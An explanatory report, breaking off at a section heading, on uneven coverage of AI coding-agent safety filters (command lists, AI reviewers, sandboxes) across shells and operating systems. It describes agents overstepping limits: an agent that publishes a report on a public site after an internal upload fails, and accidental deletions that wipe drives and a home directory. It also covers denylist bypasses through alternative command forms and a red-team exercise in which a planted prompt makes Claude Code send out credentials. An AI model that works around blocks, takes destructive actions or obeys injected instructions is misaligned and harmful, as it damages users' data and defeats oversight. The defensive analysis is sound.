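# Uneven coverage of AI agent safety filters across operating systems, shells, tools and languages

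## What agent safety filters are and what it means to cover a danger

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to run commands on a computer, edit files, query databases and operate other software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Both work in a programmer's terminal and can do much of what the programmer could do there, so their errors can do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

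A safety filter is any check that can block an agent's action, or send it to a person for review, before it causes harm. Developers often build these filters around one setting, typically Bash (the common command language of Linux) and requests in English. An agent may be able to do the same harm on Windows, through another tool, or when asked in another language, where the filter may be weaker or missing.

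### The path of a tool call

The model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and other software, called the harness, performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, a list of tools, the current directory and the name of the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands). The model replies with a tool call or a final answer. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the turn ends.

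Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the model plans to delete a folder of old build files. The first filter is the model's own training, which may make it decline, leaving no tool call to check. But developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on text, and these refusals only partly carry over to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on matched versions of harmful requests, one as plain chat and one with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found the same divergence. Some of the difference in *Behavior Beyond Text* may come from wording, because the tool versions of its prompts named specific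 tools. Its largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current agents.

If the model does issue the call, the harness compares the proposed command with written rules, a check called the command gate. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, the harness, enforces these rules and the model does not, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

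When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, either the user or a second AI model reviews it and decides. In Claude Code, the reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, because it could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the output of tools, because hostile text usually gets in there.

Once approved, the command runs as a process, and the last filter is the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on what the process can read, write or contact. The sandbox works whether or not anyone understood the command. For example, a process that may not write outside the project folder cannot delete files elsewhere, however the command was written.

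Products combine these pieces differently. Codex relies on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a user's own machine by default have no network access and can write only to the active workspace, and the optional AI reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Deleting the build folder would go ahead without review because the folder is inside the workspace. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. In its auto mode, the same shell command would go to the AI reviewer unless a rule had already allowed or blocked it.

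### Deny, allow, ask

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the command gate that terminal agents share, which has three lists. The denylist holds commands that must never run, and it overrides the other two. The allowlist holds commands that may run without approval. Any other command is on the ask-list by default and goes to the user or an AI reviewer for a decision.

Claude Code lets users write deny, ask and allow rules, and checks them in that order. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command of a cloud provider's tool but allows one harmless lookup with it, the lookup stays blocked.

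The ask-list depends on the judgment of the person answering, and people mostly approve what they are asked. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so these high rates are not proof of carelessness. The later post offers stronger evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, while the AI reviewer caught 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less attentive over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

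Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers in a made-up project had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. But the results would need a very large correction before users looked like a dependable last check. Users are also answering fewer permission prompts. When Anthropic published the results in August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. That month it made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and later versions of Claude Code extend the default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. For a growing share of work, then, no person reviews a dangerous command that the automatic filters miss.

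### Operations, forms and environments

Describing how much a filter covers requires separating what happens from how it happens. An operation is an effect, such as deleting a directory, however the agent brings it about. Chen and Lin formally define an operation as a function *o* from *S* to *S*, where *S* is the set of possible states of some aspect of a computer, such as its file system. A command performs that operation if it takes the system from state *s* to state *o*(*s*), regardless of the command's text.

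A form is one particular way of performing the operation. Take the deletion of a directory tree, meaning a folder and everything in it. In Bash one types `rm -r` and the folder's name. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, it is `Remove-Item -Recurse`. A Python program can call a function from the standard library, and somebody at a file manager selects the folder and presses a key. After each of these the folder is gone from its place. (The file manager usually moves it to a trash folder, from which the user can get it back. Whether that is the same operation depends on how finely one describes the effect. Chen and Lin, when they test whether a command deletes a file, check only that nothing remains at the old path, and by that standard the trash counts.)

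The rules in a command gate match the form of a command, but the people who write them usually want to block an operation, whatever command performs it. Chen and Lin measured this mismatch in 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub. They inferred from each list's rules which file operations it was meant to block, had a language model suggest other commands with the same effect, and ran the suggestions in a sandbox to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they targeted. The inference is approximate, as Chen and Lin acknowledge, but a list that blocks several ways of reading a secrets file was almost certainly meant to block the others too.

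A form's environment is the operating system, shell, tool, human language or medium (such as text or images) in which it occurs. Coverage is the share of an operation's forms that the filter stops within one environment. The coverage gap is the coverage in a reference environment minus the coverage in another, for the same operation. Suppose a filter stops nine of ten ways to delete a directory in Bash and four of ten in PowerShell. Its coverage is 90% in Bash and 40% in PowerShell, so the gap is 50 percentage points. Comparing deletions in Bash with uploads in PowerShell would not show whether a difference came from the shell or the operation.

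Even this simple count depends on whether a filter "stops" a command when it passes the command to the user for approval. If users approve 97% of the commands they receive, counting those commands as stopped could give a much higher coverage figure than leaving them out.

Coverage also means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions or requests that the filter stops. A filter that blocks every command has full coverage but makes the agent useless. Anthropic's figures for the AI reviewer in Claude Code, which works in two passes, show this tradeoff. The quick first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of employees' tool calls. A slower second pass, which rechecks only the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% (on a set of only 52 real cases). Coverage can therefore differ between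 two environments simply because the filter is more cautious in one of them.

### Where coverage runs out

Sometimes the filter does not exist in an environment. Claude Code's sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux system that runs inside Windows), but Anthropic provides none for Windows itself. When the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Engineers call this failing open, which means letting an action through when the filter cannot work. Failing closed means stopping the action instead. Cognition's command-line agent, Devin, fails closed if the user or the employer has required its sandbox. That sandbox does not support Windows either, so in this case Devin will not start on a Windows machine, which prevents an unprotected session but leaves the user without the agent.

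Claude Code fails open by default when its sandbox is unavailable, but it fails closed when its AI reviewer returns no verdict on an action. Its lack of a sandbox on Windows is not a limitation of the operating system, since Codex has a native sandbox there.

In other cases the action reaches the filter, but the filter misjudges it. A command gate parses the text of a command, and how well it does this varies from shell to shell. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for Bash covers the invocation the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". AI reviewers make different errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

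The remaining possibility is that the action never reaches the filter. A control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026). *guardscope* lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can turn into an effect, and eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none, through a gateway in front of the harness, to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Five of the routes escape every arrangement outside the kernel. One is the background process. The harness checks the command that launches it, but not what the process does after that command returns. Controls in the kernel catch nearly everything, but they have less to judge by because the kernel's records carry no content. Most of these findings come from analysing the designs. The experiments tested four of the 15 routes, and on those the results matched the analysis.

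Sandboxes have the same limit, even though they don't depend on how a command is worded. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra abilities through a shared protocol, have to enforce their own restrictions.

These faults require very different repairs, so it helps to identify which one is present. For example, improving the parser will not catch an action that bypasses it, and adding entries to a denylist will not provide the sandbox that is missing on Windows.

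### Mistakes and steered actions

How much coverage a filter needs depends on why the agent is acting dangerously. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons. The agent may be overeager, understanding the user's goal but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may be redirected by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic notes that the defence in every case is to block the action, but this doesn't settle how many forms of the action a filter has to recognise.

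When an agent makes an honest mistake, no one is trying to evade the filter, so the agent writes the command in its usual form. A denylist that covers the usual forms will catch most such mistakes, even if it omits hundreds of obscure forms. But the usual forms vary by environment. An agent may use PowerShell on Windows and Bash on Linux, so rules that catch its mistakes well on one system can miss them on the other, even without an attacker.

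A steered action is harder to cover, because whoever steers it can look for a form that the filter misses. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the full denylist, which is realistic because teams often keep such lists in the same repository as their code. Against that attacker, stopping 95% of forms may be little better than stopping half of them if one of the remaining 5% is easy to find. The same applies to a model with its own hidden goal, since it could also choose the form. This is the main argument for sandboxes and other limits that work however the command is worded.

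The two are harder to tell apart when an agent meets an obstacle. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's reviewer blocked it. No one was steering the agent. It was looking for another way to finish the job, and that kind of search can lead an agent to act in forms very different from its usual ones. Claude Code therefore tells the agent with each refusal not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

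## Command lists and parsers in Bash, zsh, PowerShell and cmd

A command gate has to work out what a shell will do with a line of text before the shell receives it. The shell will split the line into separate commands, replace variables with their values, remove quotation marks and start programs. If the gate parses the line differently, it approves or blocks something other than what will run. A gate therefore needs the grammar of the particular shell. Bash is the usual shell on Linux, and the default on macOS is zsh, which is closely related to Bash but has some syntax of its own. Windows has PowerShell and the much older cmd, whose languages differ from Bash's and from each other.

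### From a line of text to a decision

Anthropic documents the steps of Claude Code's gate in detail. Suppose a user has allowed `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, and denied `rm`, which deletes files. The rules are `Bash(npm test *)` and `Bash(rm *)`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The agent then proposes `cd packages/api && timeout 30 npm test`, which goes into a subfolder and runs the tests there for at most thirty seconds.

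Claude Code splits the line at the operators that join commands (`&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks), which gives two parts here. It then strips wrappers, which are programs that run another program under some condition. Its fixed list of wrappers contains `timeout`, `nice`, `nohup` and a few others. Removing `timeout` leaves `npm test`, which matches the allow rule. The `cd` part needs no rule because Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and counts moving to a folder inside the project as one of them. The line therefore runs without a prompt.

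If the agent had added `; rm -r old` to the end, the deny rule would have matched the third part and Claude Code would have blocked the whole line. Without the deny rule, the third part would have matched no rule, and the line would have gone to the user or the AI reviewer.

In general, when a line splits into several parts, one denied part blocks the whole line and one part on the ask-list causes a prompt. The line runs unprompted only if every part qualifies. Codex works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Rules* ranks the decisions as forbidden, prompt and allow, and Codex applies the strictest one that any part of the line receives.

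Claude Code applies deny and ask rules more broadly than allow rules. A deny or ask rule matches a command even inside a loop or a substitution, where the output of one command becomes part of another. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still matches it whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is one that Anthropic considers safe. Claude Code asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. This asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken approval may result in lost files, which is worse than spending a few seconds on an unnecessary prompt.

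The read-only set has exceptions because a command's name is a poor guide to its effect. `find` searches for files, but some of its options delete what it finds or run other programs, so Claude Code asks for approval when one of those options appears. `git` can execute scripts stored in the folder where it starts, so Claude Code also asks about a line that moves to another folder and then runs `git` there. For several commands, it asks about a bare asterisk because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of matching files, and the command would treat a name that looks like an option as one.

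VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a gate for its own agents that treats `find` similarly. Microsoft's *Terminal Issues* gives the default rules, which allow `find` except with options that write, delete or execute.

In Claude Code, a rule approving `git commit` covers the command but not where its output goes. If the output would overwrite a file, a separate check compares that file with the user's rules for editing files. By default, VS Code deliberately lets an approved command overwrite files in the workspace, even when this empties them, because a version control system will usually hold a copy.

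### Where matching text falls short

Even after a command is split and stripped, a Bash rule only compares text, so a program can start in ways that the rule doesn't match. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program.

The wrapper list has a similar limit. Many development tools, such as `docker exec` and `npx`, run whatever command follows their name. Claude Code does not strip these, and users cannot add to the list. A broad allow rule for such a tool therefore approves everything the tool can run, so Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command. For another group of wrappers, including `watch` and `flock`, Claude Code does not accept broad allow rules and keeps prompting for approval.

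Rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are even weaker. A rule meant to allow downloads from only one website's address can fail to match if the command's options are in a different order or the address is in a variable, and the permitted site can redirect the request elsewhere. Anthropic advises denying the shell's download programs and letting the agent use a separate fetching tool, whose rules match the site's domain name.

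Users create many allow rules by answering a prompt with "don't ask again". If the command line had several parts, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Each rule then applies to that part in later command lines, regardless of what other commands appear with it. Codex may suggest a rule when it asks for permission to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggested prefix carefully before accepting it. If the prefix is too short, the user also approves other commands that begin the same way, without having seen them.

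Codex's own parser can split only simpler scripts than Claude Code's can. It splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If there is a variable, wildcard, redirection or loop, Codex treats the entire script as one command whose program is the shell. This is cautious for allow rules, because a rule that allows `git add` no longer matches. Rules that forbid a program don't benefit, because they also have no separate command to match. But Codex's rules determine what may run outside the sandbox, and a script that no rule allows out stays inside, so a cruder parser is acceptable as long as the sandbox is on.

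In VS Code, setting a command to `false` makes the editor ask for approval before running it, but does not block it. `rm` and cmd's `del` are set to `false` by default. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes automatic approval in the terminal as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It adds that in sessions on the Copilot harness, the software may approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's rules, so some commands set to `false` may run without a prompt.

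### Rebuilding the gate for PowerShell

Each Claude Code rule applies to one tool, so `Bash(rm *)` has no effect on the PowerShell tool. A team that writes its rules on Linux and then starts work on Windows has to write them again for PowerShell, with rules such as `PowerShell(Remove-Item *)`. The check that enforces the rules also has to work differently for PowerShell.

Many PowerShell commands have more than one name. `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder's contents, can also be called as `gci`, `ls` or `dir`. A gate that compared only the text would need a rule for each name. Claude Code translates common aliases into the full name before matching, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem` covers all four. PowerShell also ignores case in command names, and so does Claude Code's matching for PowerShell. Ignoring case would be a mistake on Linux, where `rm` and `RM` are different names.

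The operators also differ. PowerShell separates commands with `|` and `;`, but supports `&&` and `||` only from version 7 on. Windows computers often have both the old program, `powershell.exe`, and the new one, `pwsh.exe`, and OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (bolinfest, 2025) notes that the two do not accept exactly the same language. A parser therefore needs to treat them as two environments.

Claude Code finds the separate commands in a line by parsing it into PowerShell's syntax tree, which records how the parts of a command are nested. This is more reliable than searching for separators, because the tree represents a semicolon inside quotation marks as ordinary text.

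Some dangers exist on only one operating system. Reading a file is usually harmless, so the built-in set allows many commands that do it. On Windows, however, a path can point to another computer, and opening it can send that computer the user's Windows credentials. Claude Code on Windows therefore asks the user before running a read-only command whose arguments include a network path, in both Bash and PowerShell. A list of safe commands copied from Linux would probably lack this exception.

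Windows has a particularly large number of commands for deleting files, because both PowerShell's and cmd's are available. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, a staff member at Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, recommends turning off automatic command execution or at least adding `rm`, `rmdir`, `Remove-Item`, `Format-` and `del /s` to the denylist. Blocking commands by name can stop harmless ones. If Cursor treats `Format-` as a prefix, the entry will also block `Format-Table`, which only arranges output in columns.

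Anthropic describes far more special cases for Bash than for PowerShell, including wrappers, `find` options and redirections. Some of these have no counterpart in PowerShell. It is hard to tell from the documentation whether the rest of the difference exists because PowerShell commands are easier to check or because its filter is newer. Comparing the two filters would require a test that performs the same operations in both shells.

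### One shell's grammar applied to another

Writing a good parser for a shell takes a lot of work, and some developers have reused one they already had. VS Code relies on Tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library with a separate grammar for each language. According to Microsoft, the editor uses the PowerShell grammar for PowerShell and the Bash grammar for every other shell, including zsh and fish. This usually works because most everyday commands look the same in Bash and zsh. The company warns that where the two conflict, the editor may approve something unexpected. Microsoft gives no example of harm from this and no estimate of how often the languages conflict in commands that agents write.

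In Cursor, the mismatch caused a false alarm. A Windows user had put `git commit` on the allowlist, but the editor still asked for permission, apparently to run a command called `n`. In *Command allowlist prompting for strange commands*, a Cursor staff member explains that PowerShell writes a line break inside text as a backtick followed by the letter n. The allowlist parser did not handle PowerShell's syntax and took the `n` for a new command. In Bash, a backtick begins a nested command, so a parser built around Bash would plausibly make this error, though the staff member doesn't say that this was the cause. The suggested workaround was to switch the terminal to Git Bash or cmd until the developers fixed the parser.

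This error caused only annoyance. It happened because the gate treated PowerShell text as a command, but a gate can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a command as text, as happened in Codex.

Codex originally tended to write Bash commands even on Windows, where they commonly failed. *Bridge command generation to powershell when on Windows* (Escardo, August 2025) changed Codex to send commands to PowerShell when it was available and to tell the model which shell it was using. More of the agent's work on Windows then depended on Codex's hand-written PowerShell parser, which turned a script into a list of program calls. Codex compared each call with its list of safe commands.

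Less than four months later, Bolin (2025), in *fix: use PowerShell to parse PowerShell*, reported that the parser treated a PowerShell construct as an ordinary word, so Codex could classify a line as safe even though it started another program. For Bash and zsh, Codex already used the Tree-sitter grammar for Bash. Bolin could not find a PowerShell grammar of the same quality, so Codex now runs a small PowerShell script that has PowerShell itself parse the proposed command and return the syntax tree.

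Using the shell's own parser removes most of the guesswork about grammar, but it can be slow. Each check in Codex had to start a PowerShell process, and by March 2026 this had become a bottleneck in its automated tests on Windows. bolinfest (2026) rejected a proposal to bypass the real parser in the tests, because they would no longer have confirmed that the product calls PowerShell correctly, and instead kept one parser process running to handle repeated requests. The gate also has to use the right PowerShell, because the old and new programs differ.

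Even a perfect syntax tree describes only a command's grammar. It does not show what value a variable will have when the command runs, or what another program will do with the text it receives.

### When one shell passes text to another

An agent on Windows often works in PowerShell but can also use cmd's commands by starting cmd from PowerShell. To delete a temporary folder with `rmdir`, cmd's command for removing directories, it might write a PowerShell line that starts cmd and passes it the deletion command as a string. The folder's path is in quotation marks in case it contains spaces. Because the whole string is also in quotation marks, the agent puts an escape character before each inner mark to show that it doesn't end the string.

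PowerShell, cmd and the program that finally runs each have their own rules for quotation marks and escapes. The escape character is the backslash in Bash and the backtick in PowerShell. In a Windows path, the backslash separates folders, and a backslash alone means the root of the current drive. If a shell handles an escape differently than the agent intended, the path can be split, and what remains may be a valid path to something much larger than the temporary folder the agent meant.

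In the thread *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor staff member confirms that certain quoting between PowerShell and cmd can cause the path given to `rmdir` to be reduced to the root of the drive. This form of deletion also bypasses the Recycle Bin.

A command gate can't easily catch this. It receives a PowerShell line that starts with `cmd`, followed by a long text argument. If it finds `rmdir` in that text, it can ask the user for approval, but the prompt shows the narrow path that the agent intended. The same staff member agreed with another participant that reviewing the command before approving it doesn't work well here, because the command looks fine until the path resolves. Cursor has a setting that protects against file deletion, but according to the thread it did not yet cover every quoting variant.

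OpenAI addressed the hazard in Codex on 19 March 2026, when it merged pull request 15207 (a proposed change to the program's code). *Add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026) added Windows safety rules to the descriptions of Codex's shell tools. Under these rules, the model should not build destructive file commands across shells, and in particular should not list paths in PowerShell and then pass them to cmd. This is good advice because a deletion that stays within one shell goes through fewer rounds of interpretation.

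But a tool description is text that the model reads, and this change adds no check to the harness. If the model still writes a deletion across two shells, the guidance can't stop it. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* makes the general point: "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary." Such guidance adds no coverage, though it may well reduce how often a model makes the mistake, and with many users even a modest reduction would spare a lot of files.

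Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, retells a GitHub report, which OpenAI has not confirmed, of an August 2026 case involving Codex using Bash on Windows. The agent put the path of a log file in the wrong position in a command, and Bash ran the contents of the log as a script. The log included Codex's own safety instructions, which quoted a command for deleting the user's home directory as an example of what never to do. Vaughan stresses that OpenAI, not an attacker, had written the dangerous text. One unconfirmed report can't show that this is common, but it illustrates that a gate that checks only the visible words of a command does not check the contents of a file the command will execute.

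### Users' reports of deleted files on Windows

The most detailed account of a wiped drive comes from a Cursor user, Aleksey_Nm (2026), in the thread *[Windows] Agent Shell*. On 28 July 2026, an agent tried to delete one temporary folder after converting some spreadsheets. The user says Windows's record of file changes shows about 210,000 deletions across all of drive D in roughly 40 seconds. The command went through cmd with escaped quotation marks, and the shell's current folder was the one the agent wanted to delete. The agent treated the resulting error as a failed cleanup, although the error messages listed folders far outside the target.

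Cursor's staff replied that the user had misconfigured nothing, that the diagnosis was correct, and that they knew of the pattern and were tracking it. Their reply is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it is not a forensic examination of the user's disk, and the details of the incident rest on the user's account.

Reports about Codex are less certain. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a cleanup command that passed through PowerShell and cmd and left the project folder empty. The user inferred the cause partly from the command's 14-second run time, which seemed too long for deleting one small folder. OpenAI's staff passed the report on for investigation without confirming the explanation. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reports the loss of 700 GB after another user asked for unnecessary project files to be deleted. *On August 12, 2026,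 between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion* reports the loss of much of drive C while Codex was in use, but the user had not found the responsible command and declined to name a cause. *CRITICAL BUG*, a similar post about Google's agent Antigravity, blames a misread path.

All of these reports remain unconfirmed. People post on a forum when they lose their files, and nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the posts can't show how often agents delete files by accident or whether they do so more on Windows than on Linux or macOS. Windows users also had weaker protection for reasons unrelated to parsing. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, and users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

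OpenAI investigated one set of deletions and found a different cause. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often in full access mode, with both the sandbox and the AI reviewer switched off. The model tried to redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux does not link the fault to Windows or to quoting, so it would be wrong to blame PowerShell and cmd for every deleted drive.

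The `HOME` mistake is still hard for a command gate to catch for a similar reason, because the command's text contains the variable's name but the damage depends on its value. According to Slashdot, OpenAI's planned remedies included updating the developer message, which is again an instruction to the model, and steering users towards safer permission settings. A later summary by Renascence, *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), cites the news site The Decoder and reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before carrying it out. That check is a real filter if the report is accurate and the harness performs it.

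Aleksey_Nm built something similar at home using a hook, a script that Cursor runs before each command. It blocks a recursive deletion if the target is the root of a drive, if the shell's current folder is inside the target, or if the path ends in the suspect combination of backslash and quotation mark. It prompts the user before any other deletion. The hook still has to recognise deletion commands by name, and if the script crashes, Cursor lets the command through. But unlike an ordinary denylist, it checks what the commands it recognises will delete. Cursor's staff called the user's hooks the strongest gate available in that setting.

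### The case for command lists

Despite these faults, command lists are worth keeping. Checking a command against a list doesn't require another model call, so it costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time. People can also read the list and change it. Teams using Claude Code can keep their rules in the project's repository, where changes to them go through the same review as changes to the code. In VS Code, users can hover over a command that ran to see which rule approved it. An AI reviewer can give reasons for its decisions, but users can't predict them by reading its rules beforehand.

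Lists are also easy to test. Codex lets rule writers include examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and it checks these examples when it loads the rule. It can also check a command against a rule file and print the decision without executing the command. A team could use this to test whether its rules stop the deletion commands in each shell its members use, but it would have to list those commands itself.

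Command lists work best against honest mistakes, where the agent usually writes the command in its ordinary form. A rule that catches these takes a few seconds to write and is worth writing, as long as the team also writes it for every other shell the agent uses.

If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, as the Cursor user did with `git commit`, but if a denylist omits a harmful command, that command may run without a prompt when the user has switched prompts off. A short allowlist with a prompt for everything else is therefore safer in a shell that the developers know less well, because unfamiliar forms go to a person or a reviewer by default. This approach produces more prompts, however, and users approve nearly all of them.

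A list does much worse against an attacker who searches for a form it doesn't cover, and each additional shell has its own names, aliases and quoting rules that the list's writer has to consider. Better parsing leaves the attacker fewer openings but can't close them all, because some of what a command will do is decided after the gate has read it, by the value of a variable, the contents of a script or the next shell in the chain.

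## Sandboxes on macOS, Linux and Windows

A program that deletes a file has to go through the kernel, because only the kernel can change what is on the disk. By that point the shell has filled in the variables and removed the quotation marks, so the kernel receives a definite path. A sandbox applies its limits at this point, so the wording of the command doesn't affect them.

In Codex, as Wiesen explains, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every process that the command starts inherits them, so a build tool can't launch a program with more access than its own. Limits like these would have contained some of the accidental file deletions, including the loss of home directories, because the agent could have written only to its project folder. The agent could still delete the project itself, since the sandbox allows any deletion inside the folder it leaves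 writable.

Some files in that folder stay protected. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command cannot change the agent's own settings, the shell's startup files or the scripts that Git runs automatically. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit these files could grant itself permissions, or add a program that Claude Code later runs outside the sandbox. Codex on Windows also blocks writes to its configuration folders and to `.git`, which holds a project's version history.

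Reading is much less restricted. By default, both products let a sandboxed command read nearly everything the user can read. In Claude Code this includes files containing passwords and keys, unless the user has blocked access to them. The network limit therefore has to keep those secrets on the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks which domain a command is contacting. Neither limit is much use alone, because a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys over an open network, or alter system files on an open disk to gain network access.

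Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the connection or making the credentials folder unreadable would have stopped the leak.

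### What macOS and Linux supply

macOS includes Seatbelt, a framework that runs a program under a profile of permitted actions. There is nothing to install, and Codex can generate a new profile whenever the limits need to change.

On Linux, developers combine several tools to build a sandbox. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, for example with the project folder writable and everything else read-only. It can also place the process in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that may be empty. Landlock restricts which files a process can use. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, Landlock has been in the kernel since Linux 5.13 and needs no administrator rights. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a network connection.

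In November 2025, Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It later moved to bubblewrap, with Landlock as a backup. OpenAI's *Windows* notes that Codex stopped supporting WSL1, the older version of Microsoft's Linux subsystem for Windows, when it made this move.

Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software on macOS, but on Linux the user has to install bubblewrap and a network relay. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy also prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until someone adds an exception. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default continues without it, so a team could turn the sandbox on for everyone and get it only on some machines.

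Linux programs in WSL2 can start Windows programs, which run on the Windows side. Claude Code's sandbox can block this only with a seccomp filter that Anthropic treats as optional. A team that moves to WSL2 for the sandbox should install the filter.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes another difference between macOS and Linux, in a separate package that sandboxes the whole Claude Code process. The package protects certain configuration files from changes on both systems. macOS checks for these files at each write, so it also protects them in repositories created during the session. On Linux, the package lists the files once, at launch, and doesn't protect any that appear later. Anthropic advises users to review what a session created if it ran unattended.

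Sandboxes also differ across operating systems in which legitimate actions they block. Claude Code's sandbox lets Git connect to an approved server over SSH, an encrypted login protocol, on Linux but not on macOS, where Anthropic recommends using HTTPS instead. Users who have to keep SSH on macOS can exclude Git's network commands from the sandbox, but those commands can then reach any server, so a sandbox that is too strict on one system can end up covering less there.

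### Why OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox

Codex had sandboxes for macOS and Linux early on (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*), but in September 2025 it still had none for Windows. Wiesen and colleagues looked at three Windows features that seemed likely to help.

AppContainer isolates an application that declares in advance what it needs to access. This works for an app with a narrow purpose, but a coding agent runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the task calls for, so nobody can list everything it will need beforehand.

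Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows. Its isolation is strong, and it would run most software. But an agent inside it would have a fresh desktop without the user's project or tools, and OpenAI would have had to build a way to connect the agent to them. Windows Home doesn't include the feature.

OpenAI also considered integrity levels, which are labels that Windows puts on processes and files. A process with a low label can't write to a file with a higher one. Codex could have run at the low level and given the project folder a low label too, without administrator rights. But the folder's label would have applied to every process, so any other low-integrity process on the computer, including one restricted because it was untrusted, could have written to the user's source code.

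OpenAI's first prototype instead combined two smaller features. Windows gives every user and group a security identifier (SID), and each file has an access control list that sets what each SID may do with it. Software can also create a SID that belongs to no real user. Codex created one named `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write to the project folder.

It then ran each command under a write-restricted token. A token records the identity and privileges of a process, and a write-restricted one allows the process to write to a file only if both the user and at least one SID on a separate list attached to the token have permission. The list contained `sandbox-write`, Everyone (a group that covers all users) and the SID of the login session. A command could write to the project, where both the user and `sandbox-write` had permission, but not to the user's other documents, where the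 user had permission but normally no SID on the list did.

The kernel enforces this, but the limit depends on permissions already on the disk. A folder that lets Everyone write to it meets the extra condition, so the sandbox can't fully protect it. Codex warns users when it finds such folders.

### From advisory to enforced network limits

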